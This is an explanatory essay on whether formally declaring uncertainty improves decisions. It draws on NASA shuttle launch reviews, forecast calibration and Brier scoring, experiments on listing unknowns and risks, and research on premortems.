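# Does Formally Declaring Uncertainty Improve Decisions?

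## What declaring uncertainty means and how to tell whether it helped

A declaration of uncertainty states, in a set form, what its author does not know or how likely the author is to be wrong. Weather services publish a chance of rain, companies list risks in their annual reports, and AI developers describe the known limitations of their models. Managers, journals and regulators often require such statements because they believe people who write down their doubts will make better judgments and decisions. Whether they do depends partly on whether and how people use the statement.

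Two NASA space shuttle launches show how different the response to declared uncertainty can be. In November 2008 a valve that regulates hydrogen flow failed during a flight of the shuttle Endeavour, and inspectors later found that a fragment had broken off it. Discovery, next in line to fly, had the same kind of valves. At its flight readiness review on 3 February 2009, where each group declares itself "go" or "no-go", engineers from Johnson Space Center said that they did not understand the flow around the valve and so could not say how likely another break was. *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes what followed. NASA postponed the launch and ran impact tests at three sites to learn whether a loose fragment could puncture the lines downstream. A second review lasted nearly fourteen hours. One chart of safety margins still had entries marked "to be determined", and during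 the meeting a test site telephoned an engineer to say it had used the wrong material, which he then reported to the room. The engineering and safety groups voted no. A third review approved the flight only after engineers had found a way to detect cracks without polishing the valves, since polishing would have voided their certification. Discovery flew safely on 15 March.

The doubts about Challenger's booster joints were in writing too. In July 1985, after hot gas had eroded a back-up O-ring (one of the seals in those joints), NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to further flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the senior managers responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers, although Mulloy testified that everyone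 had known about the problem. The Commission also found that the O-ring trouble was not mentioned anywhere in several inches of readiness paperwork. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued by telephone for a delay because of the cold. A NASA project manager discussed their concerns with the director of his centre but decided not to take them to the shuttle programme's manager. Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

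Two cases cannot establish a rule. The second review took place in an agency that had lost two shuttles, and nobody knows whether Discovery would have come to harm if it had launched in February. But the engineers in 1985 had noticed and recorded the danger, and their record did not reach the people who made the decision.

People and organizations declare uncertainty in many ways. In a premortem, people assume that a plan has failed and write down why. A list of known unknowns gives the relevant facts that the person making a judgment knows are missing. Probabilities and ranges express doubt in numbers. A risk register is a table of identified risks, usually with ratings for likelihood and severity, an owner and a response. Researchers add limitations sections to their papers, and companies publish risk statements for investors. A model card is a short document, published with an AI model,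 that gives the model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card is a longer report that a leading laboratory publishes with a new model, covering its capabilities, safety tests and risks. AI systems also declare uncertainty through their stated confidence, which is a statement, in words or numbers, of how likely an answer is to be right.

### From a private doubt to a better decision

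A doubt has to go through several steps before it can improve a decision. Someone has to notice the doubt and state it. Someone has to record it, and the person making the decision has to read it and act on it. Later, someone should check the declaration against what happened. That check comes too late for the current decision but may improve the next one.

In meteorology, Murphy (1993) drew a similar distinction in *What is a good forecast?*, which separates three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they say. Quality is the match between what they say and what happens, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. A forecaster who feels unsure but announces certainty fails on consistency. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty in this way generally causes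 "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

A forecast's quality can also differ from its value. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right but hardly ever useful. In its opposite example, a computer model predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, though it could be very valuable to the person writing the public bulletin.

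Success at an early step in the chain may make little difference at the end, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a doubt has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps from noticing to acting, independently of the others. It then leads to action about 33% of the time. An exercise that makes people certain to notice their doubts raises this to 41%. If decision-makers open only one risk register in twenty, the same exercise raises the figure from about 2% to 2.6%.

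Most research stops well before the end of this chain. A typical experiment asks people for a judgment, has them list reasons why they might be wrong, and then measures whether their confidence fell or their accuracy rose, usually within the hour and on a laboratory task. The closest thing to a count of studies that go further is *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), a review of the wider literature on training people out of biases. It looked for studies that had tested people at least two weeks after the training or had observed their real behaviour outside it. Of the 52 articles screened, 23 were proper tests of bias reduction. Twelve of those measured lasting effects, and one of the twelve also measured transfer to real behaviour. Since the search terms favoured studies that mentioned retention or transfer, the share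 in the field as a whole is probably lower. Most of the twelve found that the training still worked weeks later, especially when it took the form of a game. But only one of their 17 experiments dealt with overconfidence, and Korteling and colleagues concluded that there is not yet enough evidence that such training substantially helps people decide better in real life. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* also criticises the literature for concentrating on immediate changes.

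There is also little evidence on how declared uncertainty affects readers' decisions. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found no systematic experimental work on how people's decisions change when they are told about gaps in present knowledge, as opposed to the chances of future events. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also describes a shortage of research on how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists so that they can make informed decisions.

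### Scoring a stated probability

The step researchers can measure best is the statement of uncertainty itself, provided it contains a number. People are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen. Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of correct answers. In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2020) reports giving several dozen people trivia questions with two possible answers. Their confidence averaged 64% and they got 44% right, an overconfidence of 20 percentage points. Guessing would have got about half right, so the questions seem to have pulled people towards the wrong answer. Dorst argues that such a gap need not mean anyone reasoned badly, since even a perfectly rational person will look overconfident on a misleading test.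 "Overconfidence" here therefore means only the measured gap, not a failure of rationality.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering "50%" to everything scores 0.25. It takes its name from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it in a short paper, Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. (The original version also adds the squared gap for the event *not* happening, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question.)

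Take a manager who gives each of ten projects an 80% chance of success, and suppose that six succeed. Each success contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each failure (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64:

(6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28

Had the manager said 60% each time, the score would have been

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24

The manager was overconfident by 20 percentage points and scored slightly worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time. In general, if a share *p* of the events happen and the forecaster states *q* every time, the score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The last term is the penalty for miscalibration, here 0.2² = 0.04, and it is zero only when the forecaster states the true rate. This gives forecasters a reason to write down what they think, and Brier remarked that one who claims certainty without the skill to back it "is fooling nobody but himself".

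Ten projects are a small sample, however. If every project had an 80% chance of success and their outcomes were independent, six or fewer would still succeed about 12% of the time. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research advises putting error bounds on verification scores, especially for rare events, where samples tend to be small. Ten results are even less informative when they share a cause. Dorst imagines drawing one coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins, then tossing it 100 times. The right confidence in heads is 60% for each toss, yet the result will be 100 heads or none. If all ten projects depend on one supplier, their outcomes resemble those tosses, and we can learn little from them about the manager's calibration.

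Well-calibrated forecasts may also fail to distinguish between cases, which a decision-maker needs them to do. Giving every project a 60% chance of success matches the overall rate exactly but doesn't show which four will fail. Forecasters call the ability to tell such cases apart resolution, and the Brier score rewards it with a lower score. Kolassa, writing on how to evaluate probability forecasts, breaks down the score of 64 predictions and finds that miscalibration added 0.012 while resolution subtracted 0.061, about five times as much. In Brier's own example, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, whereas stating the true overall rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

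### When a better probability changes a choice

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens with Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value." They gain value by influencing what people do. The standard way to measure that value is a simple model of protection, which Richardson explains in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* with weather as the hazard. Protection costs *C*, and going unprotected when the event occurs costs *L*. Over many occasions, a person does best by protecting whenever the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*.

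Suppose the manager loses 100 when a project fails, and protection that prevents the whole loss costs 30. Protection is then worth buying whenever the chance of failure exceeds 30%. The manager who says "80% success" is stating a 20% chance of failure, so he or she does not buy it. Since 40% of the projects fail, this choice loses 40 per project on average. Someone better calibrated, who states a 40% chance of failure, buys protection for 30 and so saves 10 per project on average.

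If protection costs 50 instead, both people decline it and lose 40 on average, so the better forecast makes no difference. It also makes no difference if protection costs 10, because both people buy it. Correcting the forecast from 20% to 40% changes the decision only for someone whose threshold for buying protection lies between those two figures.

This explains how the same forecast can be valuable to some users and useless to others, and it gives the Brier score a practical meaning. Richardson notes that a standard skill score derived from it equals the average value of the forecasts to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example, correcting the forecast from 20% to 40% saves these users an average of 2 per project, which is half the Brier improvement of 0.04 multiplied by the loss of 100. Real organisations' ratios are not spread evenly, though. An organisation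 that can take cheap precautions against rare disasters has a very low threshold, so the difference between a 1% and a 3% chance may matter more to it than any difference around 50%.

Resolution can be worth much more than calibration here. If protecting a project costs 30, leaving all ten unprotected loses 400 in total, and protecting them all costs 300. A person who could identify the four that will fail would pay 120 to protect just those.

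The model allows only two choices, which leaves out the important option of gathering more information before deciding. At their first review in 2009, NASA's engineers said they could not give a probability, and the agency responded by gathering more information, which caused a few weeks' delay. Declaring uncertainty without giving a number can be valuable in this way if there is time to find out more and the people deciding are willing to wait.

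### Telling a declaration from a ritual

Here, a ritual is a declaration of uncertainty that people make because it is expected, and that changes neither what anyone believes nor what anyone does. Few organisations can run an experiment on their own declarations, but they can identify most rituals by asking three questions.

*Would the wording differ if the facts differed?* Boilerplate is wording so general that it would appear whether or not the stated problem was present, and it is a persistent problem in company reports. A related term, "probative blindness", comes from *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) and describes safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. Challenger's readiness certificate is an example, because its wording on the O-rings would have been the same had the joints been sound. By contrast, the "to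 be determined" entries on the 2009 chart would have disappeared once somebody had done the calculations.

*Does anyone read it?* This is often easy to check from access logs. In the safety magazine HindSight (2017), a hospital doctor, Carl Horsley, reported that his organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines, and that nearly 19% of them had been opened fewer than five times, including by the people who wrote them. That is one person's account of one organisation, and the documents were instructions more than declarations of doubt, but few risk registers come with even this much evidence about their readers. A document that nobody reads can still have helped if writing it led the author to change the plan.

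A declaration of uncertainty can alter an action only if some possible content would have led to a different choice. It need not change every choice, because a reader may weigh a warning and reasonably go ahead. The protection example suggests checking this beforehand by writing the threshold next to the estimate, such as "above 30%, we buy the protection". If nobody can name a threshold, the document may be serving another purpose. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, observe that some written safety documents help work to get past an obstacle such as a contractual requirement. Risk & Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* places risk registers on the boundary between managing risk and accounting for one's performance, and warns that the accounting can displace managing the risk.

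Challenger's launch constraint seems to fail this test. Its purpose was to stop flights, but the problem report NASA used to track it carried a handwritten note that the "constraint can be lifted by project manager". The note was read into the record of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

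## Listing unknowns and risks before making a judgment

One simple way to help people notice their doubts is to have them write a short list before they commit to an answer. The list may contain facts they are missing, reasons a different answer might be right, or things that could go wrong. Researchers who tried these seemingly similar exercises got partly opposite results. People who listed missing facts became less overconfident about trivia questions. In other experiments, students and software developers who wrote longer lists of risks were, if anything, more optimistic than those who wrote shorter ones.

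### How a list could lower misplaced confidence

In the older exercise, people list opposing reasons. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) suggested that people become overconfident because they try to justify the answer they have chosen, focusing on the evidence for it and disregarding the evidence against it. In the paper's first experiment, people listed reasons for and against each of two possible answers. In a simpler version, which psychologists call "considering the alternative", people list only reasons why a rejected answer might be right.

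In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) argued that people also neglect what they do not know. They asked people to list missing information that would help settle the question. In one of their sample questions, people choose which of four cars has the largest engine, and someone might write "I don't know what a CX-5 is". The researchers expected that writing this down would remind people how little they were basing their answer on, and so move their confidence towards the level of a pure guess, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four.

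A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows how the two prompts differ. Let *b* be the probability that the evidence in mind suggests for the chosen answer, *w* the weight (from 0 to 1) that the person gives this evidence, and *n* the number of options:

stated confidence = *w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × 1/*n*

With two options, a *b* of 80% and a weight of 0.9, the person states 77%. Noticing some missing facts might lower the weight to 0.6 and the stated confidence to 68%. The chosen answer stays ahead at any weight above zero, so the person has no reason to switch and gets no more questions right. Reasons for the other answer change *b* itself. If *b* drops to 45%, the person should switch, and some of those switches will be to the correct answer. Walters and colleagues point out that in the 1980 experiments people got 69.7% of answers right after considering the alternative, compared with 62.9%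 without the prompt.

The two prompts may be less distinct in practice. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a 2024 review, gives two accounts of why considering the opposite might work. People may split the difference between the possibilities, or the exercise may make them feel less certain and move their judgments toward the middle. If the second account is right, considering opposing reasons works much like considering missing facts.

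### The trivia experiments

In the first study by Walters and colleagues, which was observational, 134 students at the University of Colorado Boulder answered ten two-option questions. For three of the questions, they also typed their reasons for feeling more or less confident, and later rated each reason from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). The average rating was 3.45, so they had thought more about what they knew. Each additional point towards "unknown" was associated with 3.1 percentage points less confidence and 3.8 points less overconfidence. Confidence and accuracy on these three questions did not differ significantly from the other seven, which suggests that asking for reasons in general had little effect alone. The researchers acknowledge that the causation could be reversed, since students who already felt unsure may have been more willing to mention what they did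 not know.

The other two studies assigned the prompts at random. In Study 2, 254 people from a university subject pool in Los Angeles answered eight questions with four options each. One group got no prompt, another wrote down two unknowns per question, and a third wrote two reasons in favour of options they had rejected. In Study 3, 250 members of an online panel answered ten two-option questions without a prompt and then ten more with one of the two prompts. The researchers drew these questions at random from a large pool covering nine subjects, which makes it less likely that overconfidence came from selecting misleading questions.

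| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Study 2: unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| Study 2: alternatives | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Study 3: before listing unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 |
| Study 3: while listing unknowns | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 |
| Study 3: before considering alternatives | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 |
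| Study 3: while considering alternatives | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 |

In Study 2, people who listed unknowns were 8 points less overconfident than people given no prompt, with a p-value of 0.01. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the prompt did nothing, and by convention researchers call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Considering alternatives also reduced overconfidence, but with a p-value of 0.07 the reduction was not quite significant. The effects of the two prompts did not differ significantly.

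The 8-point fall in overconfidence combines a 4.3-point drop in confidence with a 3.7-point rise in accuracy. The rise in accuracy was not significant, and there is no theoretical reason to expect one, so it may well be due to chance. Without it, overconfidence would have fallen by about half as much. Considering alternatives did raise accuracy significantly, but it did not change confidence.

Study 3 gives a clearer result for the list of unknowns, because accuracy stayed flat while confidence fell by 5 points. Overconfidence fell significantly for unknowns but not for alternatives, though the difference between the two falls was again not significant (p = 0.16). Everyone answered the unprompted questions first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change. But either would have affected both groups, and confidence fell significantly further among those who listed unknowns.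 Only the list of unknowns clearly reduced overconfidence in these head-to-head tests, although later researchers such as Hu and Simmons (2022) cite both prompts as having done so.

A prompt that lowers everyone's confidence would harm people who were already well calibrated. Walters and colleagues therefore split the topics in Study 3 by whether people were normally overconfident about them. In the four topics where they were, including calories and atomic weights, listing unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. In the other five, including state populations and car fuel economy, people were already calibrated or slightly underconfident, and overconfidence barely changed, from −2.6 to −3.9 points. The difference between the two effects had a p-value of 0.063, so the evidence that the prompt lowers confidence only where it is too high is suggestive.

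On the Brier scale, the gain looks much larger in Study 2 than in Study 3. If everyone had stated the group's average confidence every time, the penalty for miscalibration would have fallen from 0.055 to 0.024 in Study 2, but only from 0.003 to almost nothing in Study 3. The published results do not show whether people also became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the first study, when each student's answers were compared with one another, those with more unknowns had lower confidence but were *more* often correct. The researchers had not predicted this, and it may be chance, but it is a little worrying. If it is real, students were lowering their confidence in the answers that were most likely to be right. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, though the data behind *Known Unknowns* are public.

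### Unknowns that a prompt cannot reach

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an analyst judging whether the country had nuclear weapons might have known that such weapons need enriched uranium but forgotten to ask whether Iraq had any. A prompt to list unknowns could remind the analyst to ask, but it would not help a novice who has never heard of enriched uranium. Walters and colleagues call the analyst's gap a retrievable unknown and the novice's an unretrievable one, and infer that the prompt works only for people with enough expertise to recognise what is missing.

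*The illusion of information adequacy* (2024) describes an experiment in which some participants read almost exclusively arguments for one side of a hypothetical merger. They had no way to know that another set of arguments existed, and they assumed they had enough information. The paper concedes that this may seem too obvious to need showing, but argues that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position.

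Listing risks may not improve calibration even among experts. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2010) studied lawyers' predictions about whether they would achieve their goals in their cases. Asking some of them to write down reasons they might fail did not improve their calibration. This does not contradict the trivia experiments, because the lawyers listed reasons for failure rather than missing facts. However, the study is closer to professional practice than those experiments are.

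### When longer lists went with more optimism

Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had 227 psychology students think about a real exam. Depending on the group, students listed three or twelve ways they might do well, three or twelve ways they might do badly, or nothing. Four weeks before the exam, some of them forecast when they would finish studying and how long they would study. The researchers averaged the two answers into a score in days, with higher scores meaning more optimism. Students who listed nothing scored 4.4, while classmates who reported their actual studying just before the exam scored 0.3. Listing three ways they might do badly lowered the forecast score to 1.1, but listing twelve left it at 4.5.

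Listing twelve ways to fail gave students none of the benefit of the short list, but it did not make their forecasts noticeably worse than having no list. A few minutes before the exam, though, students with the long list rated their chances higher than students with no list (8.0 against 7.0 on an 11-point scale), but the paper reports no direct test of that difference.

This experiment deserves little weight until somebody repeats it. The groups four weeks before the exam had only about 13 students each. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports that Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after questions about his work, and that journals had retracted eight of his papers by January 2013. One of them, like the exam study, dealt with how easily thoughts seem to come to mind. Its retraction notice calls the data "invalid"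 and holds Sanna alone responsible. The 2004 paper is not among the retractions that Retraction Watch names. Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) examined nine results from his other papers on this theme and found all of them implausibly large for the field. Schwarz replied that effect sizes vary with topic and population, and that he had no reason to think the patterns would not replicate.

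Magne Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* (2010) reports four experiments with professionals. He randomly assigned them to identify risks either briefly or at more length, and both groups gave their judgments straight afterwards. In Experiments A to C, developers estimated the hours they would need to build a piece of software and the chance that the project would go well. In Experiment D, project managers judged whether next year's edition of a conference would succeed. Each pair of figures below gives the shorter exercise first.

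| Experiment | Participants | Risks listed (mean) | Estimated hours (median) | Chance of success (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 (p = 0.3) | 80% / 80% (p = 0.10) |
| B | 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 (p = 0.2) | 80% / 85% (p = 0.2) |
| C | 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 (p = 0.09) | 70% / 80% (p = 0.05) |
| D | 29 managers, Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | not asked | 55% / 70% (p = 0.3) |

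Only one of the seven p-values reaches 0.05, and all seven come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction the researcher expected. Jørgensen relies on finding the same pattern in four countries. Stouffer's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, gives p-values of about 0.06 for the three sets of estimates and 0.016 for the four sets of success ratings. For two-sided tests, these double to about 0.12 and 0.03. This is moderate evidence that longer lists raised confidence and weak evidence that they lowered estimates.

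A lower estimate is worse only if the work takes longer. We can check this in Experiment C alone, because four companies had earlier built essentially the same system, in a median of about 700 hours. Both groups' estimates were far too low, and the group with longer lists was further off and more confident.

Jørgensen had no group that listed nothing, so the experiments cannot show that listing risks is worse than not listing them. In experiments B and C, developers doing the longer exercise also had to recall what had gone wrong in earlier projects, and in C they rated each risk for likelihood and severity, so differences between the groups may not be due to the longer list alone.

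### Why a longer list might reassure

Sanna and Schwarz attribute their result to the difficulty of recall. The idea goes back to a 1991 experiment in which people wrote down six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who wrote twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who wrote six, despite having listed more evidence, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that there were few. A student struggling to think of a twelfth way to fail might similarly conclude that failure is unlikely.

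Weingarten and Hutchinson's *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (2017) pooled 263 studies of this effect and found it to be of medium size, with the feeling of ease accounting for a third to a half of it. Several later tests did not find it. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated twelve experiments on a large national sample, in which only the assertiveness study failed to replicate. In *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, three studies with more than 300 participants each found that the number of reasons or memories people listed did not affect witnesses' confidence. The researchers then tried and failed to reproduce the 1991 result. In *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm ran two preregistered experiments with 392 people in total.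 Recalling more items felt harder but did not change people's judgments.

The most recent test, *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), comes closest to testing whether the length of a list matters. Participants wrote two or six reasons why a news headline might be true, or why it might be false. Writing six felt harder than writing two, but the number had no reliable effect on how credible the headline seemed. People who argued against a headline rated it about 1.3 points lower on a nine-point scale than people who argued for it, and writing more reasons did not undo this. The difference in difficulty may have been too small to show an effect of list length, because even two reasons felt hard to find. In the first experiment, the median difficulty was 6.8 out of 9 for two reasons and 8.0 for six. None of these later tests asked people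 to forecast their own exams or projects.

Jørgensen offers an explanation that does not depend on difficulty. People tend to name the worst risk first and stop when they run out, so a long list ends with something minor, and the item freshest in mind affects their judgment of the whole. He compares this to an experiment in which people held a hand in cold water. Most preferred to repeat a longer trial that ended slightly warmer than a shorter one that did not, although the longer trial caused more pain in total. Experiment C supports part of this account. Of the developers who wrote longer lists, 15 rated their first risk as highly severe, but only three rated their last that way.

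Writing a list may also create an illusion of control, making risks seem manageable because people have named them. In Experiment A, the two groups had rated their general competence about equally beforehand. After the exercise, 74% of those who had spent longer on risks called themselves good or very good at this kind of project, compared with 64% of the others. Experiments B and C showed gaps in the same direction. Jørgensen does not think his data can exclude any of these explanations. An experiment could help separate them by having people write a long list and then reread its worst item just before judging. The optimism should disappear if weak endings cause it, but persist if it comes from an illusion of control.

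### Length, task and timing

Short lists may help and long ones backfire, but no particular number of items separates the helpful lists from the harmful ones. Walters and colleagues asked for two unknowns, and the helpful list in the exam study had three items, while Jørgensen's longer lists averaged only three or four items in the three software experiments. The effect may depend on how soon people run out of serious entries, which on a simple software project could be after the second or third.

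The task seems a more promising explanation. A missing fact could turn out to favour any answer, so noticing it is a reason to be less sure of all of them. A risk prompts people to plan for it, and developers can influence their own projects, whereas nobody can influence an atomic weight. Experiment D is slight evidence against this explanation, because the managers had no control over how the conference went, yet the longer list was still associated with more confidence. But the experiment had only 29 people and a p-value of 0.3. There seems to be no direct test, which would have people list either unknowns or risks for the same project, at two lengths, and include a group that lists nothing.

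In all these studies people gave their judgments soon after writing, so timing cannot explain the difference. Jørgensen suspects that a delay between writing and judging would weaken the effect he found, because people would forget the last minor risk they listed, but he did not test this.

Research on breaking a task into its parts has been similarly mixed. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reviews studies in which people listed the steps of a task before predicting when they would finish. Their predictions became more realistic in some studies and did not change in others. Listing the steps seems to help less when a task has few parts, when the parts are easy, or when the task is far in the future, and making a detailed plan sometimes increased optimism. Prompts to think about obstacles lengthened people's predictions in some studies and had no effect in others. The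 paper suggests that people who want to finish soon may find reasons to dismiss the obstacles they have just named. It also tests planning backwards from the finished task, which led people to predict later completion times in four experiments. The fourth also recorded when people actually finished, and backward planning made their predictions less biased.

Jørgensen proposes a method to keep people from turning a list of risks into a general feeling about risk. They first estimate the work assuming that nothing much goes wrong. Then they list the risks, add the expected extra hours for each, and add a reserve for risks that nobody has thought of. Suppose the basic estimate is 200 hours. A 40% chance of changed requirements that would take 100 more hours adds 40, and a 20% chance of database trouble that would take 150 more adds 30. With a reserve of 50 hours, the total is 320. Listing another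 minor risk, such as a 10% chance of losing 50 hours, adds 5 hours to the estimate, whereas in the experiments it might have made the whole project feel safer.

Jørgensen had seen experienced project managers work this way, but in 2010 he was still testing whether it improved estimates. The reserve is also hard to set, because it covers unknowns that nobody can list. Past projects are a better guide to its size than further listing, because their overruns include the effects of problems nobody foresaw. Wiese and colleagues cite a study of small individual projects in which predictions based on how long earlier tasks had taken showed no bias.

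## Premortems: imagining that the plan has already failed

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and lists what could have gone wrong. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a two-page article in Harvard Business Review, introduced the method to managers. It became popular much faster than researchers tested it. For *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, Dickinson (2018) searched Google for premortems and got 278,000 results, but the five studies he described made up most of the research since Klein's article.

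### Klein's procedure

The exercise takes place after the team has heard the plan and before work begins.

1. The leader tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For the next few minutes, people independently write down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves to avoid giving offence.
3. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. They continue until the team has recorded every reason.
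4. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Contractors at US nuclear sites use a longer version, described in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) from the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of companies that work at Department of Energy facilities. The facilitator describes a failure so complete that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street. Participants spend up to 20 minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure, read them out in turn, and then work together on a response to each one. A session takes about three hours. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge the team's assumptions.

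A premortem may make the causes of failure easier to imagine by having people treat the failure as certain, a technique psychologists call prospective hindsight. Having each person write separately may also make dissent safer, because the leader has asked for bad news and everyone has to supply some.

Klein's examples illustrate both. One team was building software for military planners. In the premortem, a member who had said nothing during the long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. They needed only a reason to speak up, not more imagination. In another project's premortem, a senior executive said that the team had run out of time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the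 90-minute kickoff meeting. Perhaps nobody had thought of them, or nobody wanted to raise them.

If premortems work by helping people imagine causes of failure, someone planning alone can benefit too. If they instead work by making dissent safer, they should help most in teams where people are afraid to speak, and a manager who reacts badly to the first few reasons people give could ruin the exercise.

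### Where the 30% figure comes from

In an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they imagined it might happen, as Collins explains in *The premortem*. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. This experiment, published 18 years before Klein's article, is the source of the claim in many descriptions of the premortem that it improves foresight by 30%.

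Klein's article reported the finding as a 30% increase in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", which, as Collins points out, is a different claim. Suppose someone lists ten reasons when asked what might go wrong and thirteen when told that the plan has failed. The number of correct reasons also rises by 30% if the three extra reasons are as good as the first ten, but if all three are wrong, it doesn't rise at all and the list becomes less accurate on average. The actual increase is probably in between, since people tend to think of the most important causes first.

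Others have repeated the claim and changed it further. EFCOG tells its members that assuming failure increases the ability to identify risks by "up to 30%". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), written for AI designers, repeats Klein's sentence almost word for word but leaves out "correctly". The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* says that people have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes" when they imagine that an event has already occurred. This replaces identifying the reasons for outcomes with identifying the outcomes themselves, and a 30% increase with a 30% success rate, which would be worse than chance on a yes-or-no question.

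### Premortems lower confidence

The best-supported effect of a premortem is lower confidence in the plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students judge a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu epidemic. One group did a premortem. The others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, critiqued the plan, or served as a control group. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list did. The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative because both groups looked for faults, but only the premortem group assumed that the plan had failed. That group's larger drop in confidence supports the idea that treating failure as certain has an effect of its own.

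The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. So a project manager who asks how confident the team is right after it lists reasons for failure will hear a lower number than one who waits for the solutions. The higher number may be justified, because a plan deserves more confidence once its faults are corrected. It may also reflect the illusion of control that could explain why longer risk lists went with more optimism. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody carried out the plan.

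Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with a more familiar plan. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university that reported a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords or lose network access. Some then imagined that the plan had failed completely, others that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more after the premortem than in either of the other groups (p = 0.024). Imagining success made no significant difference compared with the control.

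In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a premortem alone and those who did one in groups. Group discussion therefore may not be necessary to lower confidence, although such a small experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence on whether premortems make dissent safer, because the students had no manager to offend and had not written the plan.

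The premortem has a less consistent advantage over other pessimistic exercises. Two earlier experiments at the same university, Michigan Technological University, compared it with imagining a worst-case scenario. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In the other, 82 people evaluated an unfamiliar and more complex plan, and the premortem produced more reasons.

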